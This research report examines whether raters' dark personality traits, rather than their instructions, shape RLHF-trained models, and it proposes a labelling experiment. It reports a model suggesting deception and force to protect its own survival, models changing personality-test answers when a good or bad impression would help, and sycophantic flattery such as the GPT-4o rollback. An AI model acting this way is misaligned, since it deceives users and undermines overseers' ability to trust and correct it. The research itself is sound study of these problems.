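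The most encouraged traits were structured formatting (0.17), greater length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). People tended to reject answers that were concise (−0.09), evasive (−0.07), open about their own limits or uncertainty (−0.05) or refusals (−0.05). "Encouraged" means only that the trait was associated with people's choices. For example, people may have preferred longer answers because those answers contained more correct information.

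Some of these preferences could be mistaken for the influence of raters with dark personality traits. A model that is confident and rarely admits its limits may seem a little narcissistic, even though the votes came from a general crowd. A mild dislike of refusals could also help a manipulative answer. In the business partner example, an outright refusal would be at a small disadvantage against the manipulative draft, even if no rater liked manipulation.

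Different kinds of annotator encouraged much the same things. In one dataset, two experts and two non-experts labelled each pair. The strength of their preference for length was 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts and 0.37 for both non-experts. GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.38 on the same data. Length influenced the experts less, but this difference was small compared with the preference both groups shared. Dark traits could divide raters more than expertise does, though probably on far fewer pairs.

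Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, also presents Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers a list of written principles that would explain a set of preference labels. He uses it to compare individual users and demographic groups. If a dataset included raters' SD3 scores, researchers could produce one list for high scorers and another for low scorers. This might reveal an unexpected difference, such as a liking for threats, that a fixed list of traits would miss.

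### What ordinary feedback does to a model

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers then trained them further on the pairs, either with a reward model and reinforcement learning or with DPO. The changes below are relative to the original models and averaged over all four models and both methods.

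| Measure | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a provocative text | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | How often the model agrees with 1,152 stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Machine ethics | Recognising that 983 immoral acts are wrong | 31% better |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to 817 questions | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Revealing information the user asked it to protect | 12% more leakage |

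The rises in bias and ethics scores may have the same cause. The bias test measures whether the model agrees with a stereotype, and the ethics test measures whether it agrees that an act is against human morality. Every act in the ethics test is immoral, so a model that says "yes" more often would look both more prejudiced and more ethical. The researchers suggest that the rise in bias comes from sycophancy, which feedback on helpfulness encourages. Testing the models on harmless acts as well would show whether their moral judgement had improved.

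Most of the change in bias and truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning. That stage uses only the preferred answers, so the model can learn their faults even when the rejected answers were worse. For example, raters chose the less toxic answer on average, but Perspective API still gave a high toxicity score to 5.7% of the preferred answers, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

Some individual labels look malevolent. In one pair, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the rater preferred an answer recommending malware to one that was only a question about how the user planned to do it. The rater is anonymous, so the choice might reflect callousness, haste or a belief that raters should prefer the more complete answer.

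Li and colleagues used influence functions to find out which labels matter most. These functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. In some cases, a few examples appeared to cause most of a change in behaviour. If the labels were linked to raters' trait scores, the same method could test whether high scorers' labels contribute more than their share to harmful behaviour, without training a new model for every group. But the method relies on approximations, so comparing models trained on different groups would provide stronger evidence.

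The models were small, and their training data lacked the kind of extra safety labels that commercial developers have used. Even so, the results suggest that when a model gets worse after RLHF, the raters' personalities may not be the cause. The raters may have been ordinary people who chose the more helpful answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. Findeis and colleagues mention this case and a later one, in which flawed personality training led OpenAI's models to talk about goblins excessively. The rollback shows that an unwanted trait can reach the public, but it does not by itself identify whose preferences, if anyone's, encouraged the flattery, and an ordinary preference for agreement could have been enough to produce it.

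### Testing trained models with questionnaires

One way to look for raters' traits in a model is to give it the SD3. An early study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 this way and found elevated Machiavellianism and narcissism, even in models trained to follow instructions. Those models date from 2020 to 2023 and have since been replaced. The scores also could not show that raters were responsible.

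Later work has cast doubt on models' personality scores. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that the scores change when researchers reword a question without altering its meaning or reorder the response options. Models also often agree with contradictory statements, such as "I am extrovert" and "I am introvert".

Popa and colleagues then tested whether models change their answers to suit the situation, as job applicants do. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, a test called TRAIT, which turns statements from questionnaires such as the SD3 into realistic scenarios. In the baseline condition, they told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the second, the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and the third described a psychological evaluation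 for a court. The researchers also created job and court settings in which a bad impression would be an advantage.

Most models had lower dark-trait scores when a good impression would help them and higher scores when a bad one would. Machiavellianism and narcissism shifted most consistently, while psychopathy varied more between models. The job settings generally had larger effects than the court settings. Directly telling a model to make a bad impression had a much larger effect than hinting at it.

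A single score is therefore weak evidence of what a model learned from its raters. Comparisons between models are more reliable if every model gets the same prompt, as in the experiment that trained models on questionnaire answers. Even then, two models may differ in how strongly they respond to the prompt, and RLHF could increase that sensitivity. A model whose raters punished openly dark statements might learn to deny manipulating people while still drafting the message to the business partner. A trait experiment should count such messages as well as questionnaire answers.

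### When raters also write the prompts

Ali and colleagues gave all raters answers from the same pool, so a group's interests could not change the topics its model learned about. But on Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts before they vote, so someone high in dark traits might ask for different things as well as prefer different answers.

The prompts in *The Company You Keep*, which ask for approval of dark conduct, show what such requests might look like. If the people who write such prompts also reward approving answers, the model gets many consistent labels favouring approval and few from other raters to counteract them. But if they reward honest answers as often as other raters do, their prompts could improve the model by giving it more practice at disagreeing with such users.

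Researchers could separate these effects by having high and low scorers each write prompts, then having both groups label the answers to all of them. They would train a model on each of the four combinations of prompt writers and labellers. If the models trained on high scorers' prompts were more manipulative whichever group did the labelling, the prompts would be responsible. If manipulation depended on who did the labelling instead, a developer could keep the prompts and have other people label the answers.

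## Instruction experiments: how far guidelines override personal judgement

In the studies so far, researchers mostly asked people for their own opinions, but paid raters usually get instructions too. If raters follow detailed instructions, their Machiavellianism may make little difference to their labels, whatever they privately think of the answers. The evidence suggests that detailed guidelines remove much of the disagreement between raters, while short ones barely affect it.

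### Giving a view or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written rule, such as a social media company's content policy, even if they disagree with it.

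To compare the two, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Extra guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
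| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The descriptive group agreed 73.9% of the time, but annotators who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time, because one label was much more common than the other.

The detailed guidelines cut disagreement from 26.1% to 6.3%. The control group, which received only a more formal question and a short definition, disagreed about as much as the descriptive group did, and on much the same posts. A brief instruction to prefer "helpful and harmless" answers might therefore leave RLHF raters relying mostly on their own views.

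Röttger and colleagues did not measure personality, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how guidelines might change a trait's effect. If a trait explained the same share of the disagreement in both groups, the guidelines would halve its effect on the labels. The variance a trait explains grows with the square of its effect, so cutting that variance by three quarters halves the effect. The true reduction could be larger or smaller, depending on whether guidelines mainly settle the disagreements that come from personality.

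Even the layout of a labelling task can change the labels raters give. Course slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describe an experiment in which the share of items labelled as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across five task designs. A study of raters' traits should therefore give everyone the same layout as well as the same rules.

### What OpenAI told its raters

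OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is a well-documented example of prescriptive labelling. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with its researchers' own, using a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement, although Lodoen and Orchard describe this as selecting raters who agreed with each other.

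OpenAI also hired some raters without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. So screening does not seem to have made raters more alike, though the two groups may have compared different answers.

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the earlier example of the user who wants to buy out his business partner, a conscientious rater could have chosen the manipulative answer B under the first instruction and the honest answer A under the second. An analyst who saw only the first set of labels might mistake the effect of the instruction for callousness. The researchers wrote that the exact effect of different instructions on labels and on the model needed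 more study.

The guidelines for the final evaluations still left much to personal judgement. Raters could prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or slightly more harmful if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as legal advice. A Machiavellian rater and a kind one might well disagree about what counts as "slightly". In borderline cases, raters were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. A rater who would happily receive answer B could choose it and believe they had followed the instructions.

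OpenAI originally asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Raters instead checked for particular faults, such as sexual content or denigrating a protected group. This change probably reduced the influence of raters' personalities, but a polite and manipulative message to a business partner could still pass several of these checks.

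### Choosing the more harmful answer

Anthropic gave its early raters more freedom to interpret the criteria. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 workers had at one stage supplied about 80% of the data. If they contributed equally, each supplied about 4% of it, so a single worker with strong dark traits could have had more influence than the 3% minority in the earlier calculations.

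Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers. The researchers presume that this is why their models became somewhat more honest, but they did not compare the results with those from a group that wasn't given the instruction. Workers still often preferred answers with broken web links. They may have accepted the rule but not checked the links.

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Workers provoked the model, read two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic then trained a reward model to give the more harmful replies lower scores. A worker who chose a cruel reply was therefore following the instructions and helping to make the model less cruel.

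The same trait could therefore have opposite effects under different instructions. Suppose a rater enjoys manipulation and always clicks the more manipulative answer. If the task is to choose the more helpful answer, these labels train the model to manipulate. In red-teaming, where the task is to choose the more harmful answer, they train it not to. A rater who recognises manipulation and approves of it could be very useful in red-teaming, while one who fails to notice the harm would give labels close to random.

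The instruction also made red-teaming conversations more and more harmful, because each conversation continued from the reply the worker had chosen. The researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others mostly ask workers to choose the better reply.

### Whether a trait effect is an error

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were training InstructGPT towards their own preferences, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered the raters' questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this "extension", since raters extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. Developers can also treat raters as a source of evidence about facts or public opinion, or give them authority to decide on the public's behalf.

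Under extension, a rater who rewards manipulation against the developer's wishes has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule the rating. If raters are supposed to represent the public, however, people high in dark traits belong in the pool in proportion to their numbers. Removing them might make the model safer, but the developer could no longer call the pool representative.

Raters may not know whose standards they are meant to apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that someone told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers could reasonably apply company policy, community standards or their own values. If dark traits affect only raters who apply their own values, a developer could reduce the effect by telling raters whose standards to use.

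### When principles conflict

Even raters who want to follow the rules need to interpret them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how often a list of principles settles which of two answers is better. They used 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The answers came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

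At least two principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured one answer over the other, or all those that did favoured the same one. Raters have to use their own judgement when principles conflict or when none favours either answer, so personality could affect more than 15% to 20% of pairs.

Suppose raters high in dark traits choose manipulative answers 20 percentage points more often than other raters, but only when principles conflict. Across the whole dataset, the difference would be 3 or 4 points. A developer who checked only average agreement could easily miss it.

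Human labels also went against the principles when these all favoured the same response, in 28.9% of such cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that annotators misread or ignored the principles. But Buyl and colleagues chose the 21 principles, and the raters were not given that list. GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured, and it may have misjudged some. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the principles in under 1% of cases, but only because it was agreeing with its own earlier judgements. These percentages therefore do not show how often raters disobey guidelines.

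The study also tested whether models learned how raters prioritised the principles. Reward models fine-tuned on the Anthropic labels ranked only 14% to 21% of pairs of principles in a different order from the human labels. The language models trained with those reward models differed on 44% and 71% of pairs, slightly more than before training. Raters' priorities therefore shaped the reward models but apparently not the language models. However, Buyl and colleagues asked the language models to choose between two answers, and those choices are weak evidence of what the models would write.

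Developers can fill gaps in guidelines as raters find them. *Writing great instructions*, a guide from the annotator supplier Mercor, recommends adding annotators' regular questions to the instructions. This works only if raters realise that a case is unclear and ask about it. A rater high in psychopathy who sees nothing wrong with answer B probably would not ask.

The method in *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) could reveal such cases, because annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. If Machiavellian raters chose answer B and cited the rule about helping the user, the developer could clarify that rule. If they cited no rule, or one that clearly favoured answer A, rewording the guidelines would probably not help much.

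### AI judges with written principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe an early test of such judges at Anthropic. They observed that models trained with RLHF can produce text consistent with narcissism, psychopathy and sycophancy, but did not attribute this to raters' personalities. In one example, they asked a model trained only on helpfulness labels how it would protect something essential to its survival, and it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. Telling raters to reward only helpfulness might produce such answers even if the raters are kind, though the answer to one leading question is not enough to show this.

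Kundu and colleagues tried to discourage five traits in language models, including a stated desire for power and a tendency to take risks. For each trait, one model wrote test questions and another wrote two answers to each question. A third model received one of four written principles at random and estimated which answer better fitted that principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these estimates. This reward model discouraged the five traits better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

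The researchers then replaced the specific principles with one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", which worked almost as well. Crowd workers also judged the resulting language model nearly as harmless as one trained with principles aimed at specific harms. But detailed principles gave finer control, and the researchers warned that a short one leaves important moral questions to an AI model whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

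AI judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are written. In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a labelling prompt without changing its intended meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

Longer guidelines may not solve this. *AIR* (2025) varied how AI judges labelled preference data while keeping the prompts and answers fixed. It recommends having the judge give each answer a simple score, without detailed guidelines or pairwise comparisons, because models trained on those scores did better on benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues measured agreement between people, so their result is compatible with this one. Benchmark scores also may not reflect how readily a model helps users manipulate others.

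### The people who write the rules

The people who write an AI judge's rules can have far more influence than any small group of raters. The 3% minority in the earlier calculation moved the overall rate of choosing manipulation by only 0.6 points, while a rule that makes the judge choose manipulation 20 points more often moves that rate by 20 points.

Rule-writers may still have less control than this suggests. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that its model compared answers using one principle at a time, chosen from the list. If three of ten principles favour answer B and each principle is equally likely to be chosen, about 30% of the labels will favour B, even if the writers cared much more about the other seven. The number of principles on each side then sets unstated priorities.

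Written rules are also easier to challenge than a rater's private taste. A colleague can read a principle that rewards persuasion by any means and object to it before training starts. A representative outside group could also choose the principles, an approach that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes under the name Collective Constitutional AI. Rule-writers are often too few for a statistical study of their traits, so it may be more useful to test their rules on pairs such as the two answers about the business partner.

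## How to measure raters' traits and separate them from instructions

To separate a trait effect from an instruction effect, researchers have to measure raters' traits and vary their instructions in the same experiment. Röttger and colleagues varied annotators' instructions without measuring personality, while the annotation studies measured personality under one set of instructions at a time. Researchers also need trustworthy trait scores, and the Short Dark Triad (SD3) has weaknesses that could hide a real effect or create a false one.

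### How well the SD3 measures dark traits

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer a scale's statements consistently. An alpha of 0.75 means, roughly, that three quarters of the variation in scores reflects something the statements share and the rest is noise. In *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*, the SD3's alpha was 0.76 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and 0.73 for psychopathy. *Civic Engagement and Personality* reports 0.79 for Machiavellianism but only 0.67 for psychopathy and 0.64 for narcissism.

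These values are high enough for finding correlations across many people, but too low to measure one person's trait precisely. With an alpha of 0.73 and the spread of psychopathy scores that Garcia and Rosenberg found among crowd workers, a worker who scores 2.5 could easily have a true score anywhere between 1.9 and 3.1.

The scales also overlap. In the sample with alphas of 0.76 and 0.73, Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.52, or about 0.70 after dividing by √(0.76 × 0.73) to correct for measurement error. In *Revisiting the Structure of the Short Dark Triad*, Persson, Kajonius and Garcia (2019) analysed three samples, the largest of 17,740 people, and found that the statements about Machiavellianism and psychopathy mostly reflected one general factor, while those about narcissism were more distinct. *Validation of the Short Dark Triad in a German Sample* found instead that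 three separate factors best fitted the answers of its 969 participants.

Even if the traits are distinct, the SD3 separates them poorly. Suppose researchers subtract each rater's psychopathy score from their Machiavellianism score to isolate what is specific to Machiavellianism. Given the figures above, and if the two scores have equal variance, the difference has a reliability of only about 0.47. An experiment could therefore show that dark traits affect labels with much less data than it would need to show which trait is responsible. A sensible approach would be to name one main predictor in advance, such as D or the average of the two scores, and treat results for single traits as exploratory.

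Narcissism has a different problem, which is that two tests of it may measure different things. In *Unveiling the Dark*, Tommasi, Lauriola and Saggino (2025) gave 504 Italians both the SD3 and a shorter test called the Dirty Dozen. After correction for noise, the two tests correlated at 0.93 for Machiavellianism but only 0.72 for narcissism. The researchers think that the SD3 mainly measures grandiose narcissism, whereas the Dirty Dozen also picks up the vulnerable kind, which involves insecurity. If insecure people enjoy a chatbot's flattery most, an experiment that used only the SD3 could miss them.

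### Careless raters can look psychopathic

Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 1 to 5 will average about 3. How unusual that average looks depends on what other people score. The table compares a random clicker with the 997 crowd workers Garcia and Rosenberg tested.

| Trait | Workers' average (standard deviation) | Random clicker's expected score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
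| Machiavellianism | 2.98 (0.67) | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Narcissism | 2.73 (0.65) | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| Psychopathy | 1.86 (0.60) | 3.00 | 1.90 |

A rater who answers a personality questionnaire at random will look average on Machiavellianism but extremely high on psychopathy. If the same rater also compares answers at random, they will choose the manipulative one half the time, which is more often than most people do. Psychopathy will then seem correlated with a preference for manipulative answers even if the two are unrelated.

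Even a few careless raters can create a false correlation between psychopathy and manipulative choices. Suppose attentive raters choose the manipulative answer in 20% of 40 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and psychopathy has no effect on their choices. Psychopathy and manipulative choices will still correlate at about 0.10 if 2% of all raters answer everything at random, and at about 0.34 if 10% do. The same careless raters produce almost no correlation between Machiavellianism and manipulative choices, so an effect that appears only for psychopathy is a reason to suspect careless answering.

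Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, found this pattern with psychiatric questionnaires, though they did not test the SD3. They had 386 people fill in the questionnaires online and play a learning game. Each questionnaire contained an infrequency item, a statement that almost nobody can truthfully endorse. One example would be a claim to have competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics, which never took place.

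The infrequency items flagged 22% of participants as careless. These participants averaged 10.2 on a scale of manic symptoms, compared with 3.9 for the others. Removing them cut the share of participants above the clinical threshold from 13% to 4%, and many correlations between symptoms and performance in the game disappeared. Unless careless participants were rare, larger samples made false correlations more likely to reach significance, because they gave a more precise estimate of a biased figure.

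Checking performance in the game worked less well. Only 7% of participants did no better than chance, and removing them left most of the false correlations in place. In a second experiment with a different game, either check was enough. A study of raters should include both infrequency items in the questionnaire and easy comparisons among the pairs.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalysed three online datasets in which people answered psychiatric questionnaires and rated their confidence in simple decisions. In one dataset, the average correlation with confidence was 0.13 for ordinary questionnaire statements but −0.04 for reverse-worded statements, which were reverse-scored to match. A real link between symptoms and confidence should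 have produced similar figures for both, so much of the apparent link probably came from a habit of giving high ratings. This is a reason to have raters choose between two answers in random order, since a tendency to agree cannot favour either one.

If psychopathy makes people careless, removing careless raters will disproportionately remove those high in psychopathy. Zorowitz and colleagues looked for the same problem in depression. Patients failed attention checks in 10 of 45 sessions and healthy people in 6 of 20, so depression did not seem to cause failures. But the samples were small, and depression is a poor guide to psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness. Researchers should publish results with and without the careless raters.

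### Why anonymous answers can work where hiring tests fail

A questionnaire about dark traits works only if people know their own traits and admit to them. *What is malevolence?* cites evidence that people high in dark traits tend to conceal them but have at least partial insight into them. Many people do admit to such traits when nothing is at stake. In one analysis of more than 37,000 survey responses, over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering with them, though some respondents may have clicked at random.

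Tommasi and colleagues found that scores on the SD3 and Dirty Dozen scales had correlations of −0.55 to −0.19 with a measure of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably. They take this as a sign that people understate their dark traits. But people who really behave well may also score high on social desirability, so the correlations probably exaggerate the problem.

Raters who understate their traits do limited harm to research if they all do so equally. If everyone understates their psychopathy by half a point, the raters' ranking stays the same, and so does the correlation between their scores and their labels. Uneven understatement is worse, particularly if the raters who most favour manipulation also understate the most. Researchers can reduce the incentive to understate by storing scores under code numbers and promising that the scores will not affect pay or future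 work.

*The Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Triad* points out that most dark-trait questionnaires were developed with people who had little at stake, whereas job applicants have a much stronger reason to lie. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* reviews experiments in which researchers told participants to fake their answers. Psychopathy scores were significantly lower when people tried to look good than when they answered honestly. The results for narcissism and Machiavellianism were inconsistent, and several went in the unexpected direction. PsyPost's *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* describes an experiment with the Short Dark Tetrad, a similar test that adds sadism. Employers therefore can't assume that every applicant's true scores are a bit higher than reported.

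The SD3 would not be a good screen even if applicants answered honestly, because extreme scorers are rare. If 30 of 1,000 applicants would reliably favour manipulation, a test that flagged 70% of them and 10% of everyone else would flag 21 of the 30, along with 97 acceptable raters. Those 97 would make up 82% of the rejected applicants. If two thirds of the 21 faked their answers successfully, the test would flag only seven of the 30, along with the same 97 acceptable raters.

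*Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* explores one possible improvement, in which people choose between statements instead of rating each one, making it harder to deny them all. A simpler option for an employer is to test the labels by mixing pairs with a known correct answer into the ordinary work and checking how each rater labels them. A rater who privately likes manipulation but "fakes" the right choice on these pairs is doing the job properly. The pairs must look like all the others, or a rater could behave well only on the test.

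### A proposed labelling experiment

The following design is a proposal. Researchers would recruit raters for a study of AI answers and give them the SD3, with infrequency items, about a week before any labelling. The gap makes the test's questions about revenge and manipulation less likely to influence the labels. The scores should still hold after a week, since *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a review of research on the dark triad and empathy, reports that the SD3 gives similar scores when people retake it.

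Each rater would then compare 40 pairs of answers. In every pair, one answer (the "dark answer") is manipulative, cruel or flattering and the other is not. Both have about the same length, layout, factual accuracy and writing quality. A separate panel would check this before the experiment, and the researchers would drop any pair in which one answer is clearly better written.

In half of the manipulation pairs, the manipulative answer should also get the user a better result, which helps separate raters' indifference to harm from a liking for manipulation.

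The raters would also see ten neutral pairs, with no manipulation, cruelty or flattery. In each, one answer is plainly wrong, for instance because it discusses a different question. If the researchers require at least eight correct choices, a rater who chooses at random has about a 5% chance of passing. A rater who gets 97% of such pairs right will almost always pass.

Chance would decide which of these instructions a rater receives:

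- **Own preference:** choose the answer you would rather an AI assistant gave.
- **Written rule:** choose the more helpful answer, but reject any answer that manipulates, demeans or flatters at the expense of accuracy.
- **Rule with examples and pay:** follow the written rule, study several worked examples and earn a bonus for each label that matches an expert panel's.

The last instruction adds both examples and a bonus, so either could explain a difference between it and the plain rule. A fourth group with examples and no bonus would separate their effects, but would require more raters. After labelling, all raters would look at some pairs again and say which answer was more manipulative. This would show whether raters who chose a manipulative answer had recognised it as manipulative.

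### Analysing the choices

A mixed model with baselines for both raters and pairs suits this design. For rater i and pair j, it could take the form

log-odds of choosing the dark answer = a + b·Ti + c·Rule + d·Paid + e·(Ti × Rule) + f·(Ti × Paid) + ui + vj

Ti is the rater's trait score in standard deviations from the average. Rule equals 1 under the written rule and 0 otherwise, and Paid equals 1 under the rule with examples and pay. ui and vj are the baselines for the rater and the pair.

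The trait effect is b when raters judge by their own preference, b + e under the written rule, and b + f under the rule with examples and pay. The instruction effects for a rater with an average trait score are c and d. If e = −b, the written rule removes the trait effect completely.

Log-odds are a convenient scale because the Bradley-Terry model also uses them. If b is 0.2, a rater one standard deviation above average chooses as if the dark answer's reward were 0.2 higher. The effect in percentage points depends on how popular the dark answer already is. It raises a 45% chance of choosing that answer to 50%, but a 5% chance only to 6%. A rule that makes dark answers unpopular will therefore shrink the percentage-point difference between high and low scorers even if e is zero. The researchers should report results on both scales.

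The model should also let the trait effect vary from pair to pair. Otherwise, a few unusual pairs could produce a result that looks general. Suppose b averages 0.2 across all possible pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error of the average would be about 0.09 with ten pairs and about 0.05 with 40.

| Result for high scorers | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
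|---|---|---|
| More dark choices only under own preference | Their tastes differ, but they follow rules | State the rule |
| More under the written rule too, but not with examples and pay | They misread the rule or make little effort to apply it | Add examples and check labels |
| More under every instruction | They do not recognise the harm, or they excuse it | Use test pairs and give disputed pairs to other raters |
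| More errors on neutral pairs and choices near 50% everywhere | They are careless | Improve attention checks |

If the difference persists under every instruction, it becomes important to ask the follow-up question about whether raters recognise the manipulative answer. Those who don't may need training. Better examples would probably do little for raters who recognise it and choose it anyway, even when it loses them a bonus.

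Carelessness is easiest to distinguish from a taste for dark answers when some of those answers are popular. If most raters choose a flattering answer 60% of the time and a manipulative one 20% of the time, a careless rater will move towards 50% on both, choosing flattery less often and manipulation more often. A rater who likes dark answers will choose both more often. Researchers should therefore include pairs in which raters usually choose the dark answer and pairs in which they usually reject it.

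### What random assignment cannot fix

Researchers can randomly assign instructions but not psychopathy. Age, sex and politics therefore remain possible confounders, as in the annotation studies, and so do education, income and experience with chatbots. Adjusting for them fails if researchers overlook one or measure it badly, and adjustment may also remove part of the trait's real effect.

The interaction terms are better evidence of causation. Raters were randomly assigned to receive the written rule, so if the gap between high and low scorers shrinks under it, the rule caused the change. The rule may have altered the effect of psychopathy itself or of something correlated with it, such as being young. That distinction may not matter to a developer, since the rule would reduce the gap either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to screen raters for psychopathy, because the trait might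 be the wrong thing to screen for.

### How many raters the experiment needs

Noise makes any real effect look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and the choice of dark answers is 0.15, the trait scores have a reliability of 0.75 and the raters' choices have a reliability of 0.60. The expected correlation in the data is

0.15 × √(0.75 × 0.60) ≈ 0.10

For a small correlation r, the number of raters needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold is about

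n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

Detecting a correlation of r = 0.10 requires about 780 raters, all working under the same instruction. That is already far more than most of the annotation studies had.

Testing whether an instruction changes the trait effect takes more people. Suppose the correlation is 0.10 when raters follow their own preferences and zero when they follow the written rule. If different raters work under each instruction, both correlations have their own sampling error, so each group must be twice as large. The experiment needs about 1,570 raters per group, or 3,140 in total. If the rule only halves the trait effect, the difference shrinks to 0.05 and the experiment needs four times as many raters.

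Having every rater work under both instructions is much cheaper. Subtracting each rater's rate of dark choices under the rule from their rate under own preference removes personal habits that affect both. If the two rates have the same spread and correlate at k, the trait's correlation with the difference is 0.10/√(2(1 − k)).

| Design for detecting a difference of 0.10 | Total raters |
|---|---|
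| Separate groups for the two instructions | 3,140 |
| Same raters, k = 0 | 1,570 |
| Same raters, k = 0.3 | 1,100 |
| Same raters, k = 0.5 | 780 |

The number of raters needed falls by half even if the two rates are uncorrelated, and by three quarters if their correlation, k, is 0.5, although each person does twice as much labelling.

Having each rater work under both instructions risks carry-over. Raters who have just applied a rule against manipulation may keep applying it when asked for their own preference. It is better to randomise the order, use different pairs for each instruction and leave a few days between sessions. Giving everyone the own-preference task first would also avoid this problem, but fatigue and practice would then affect only the ratings made under the rule. The researchers can also analyse each rater's first session separately. Carry-over cannot affect that analysis,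 but it has less power because it compares different groups of raters.

Having each rater label more pairs reduces the number of raters needed, but only up to a point. If labels from 40 pairs have a reliability of 0.60, labels from 80 pairs have a reliability of 0.75, and the number of raters needed for one instruction falls from 780 to about 620. Even perfectly reliable labels would require over 460 raters, because the trait scores would still be noisy.

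Another way to save money is to give the SD3 to about 840 people and pay only those who score in the top and bottom quarters to label answers. These 420 raters give about as much statistical power as 780 unselected ones because their scores are further apart. But nobody with an average score takes part, so the researchers cannot tell whether the trait effect rises steadily or appears only at the top of the scale.

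### How to show that an effect is too small to matter

A statistically insignificant result does not show that traits are harmless. In a study of 200 raters, a measured correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.14, so the true effect could be larger than the one in the calculation above.

An equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies between that value and its negative, they can reject effects of that size or larger. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of this result requires about 850 raters for limits of ±0.10 and about 3,400 for limits of ±0.05.

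The limits should be based on the consequences for a model. Suppose a developer decides that recruiting a pool half a standard deviation higher on psychopathy must not change the choice rate on a near tie by more than one percentage point. If average raters choose the dark answer 45% of the time, the earlier approximation, p(1 − p)·b·t, gives 0.45 × 0.55 × b × 0.5 = 0.01, so b must be below about 0.08. An interval for b from −0.03 to 0.06 would then support the claim that the trait's effect on such pairs is too small to matter. That conclusion would not extend to pairs with other kinds of harm, or to raters with more extreme scores than those in the study.

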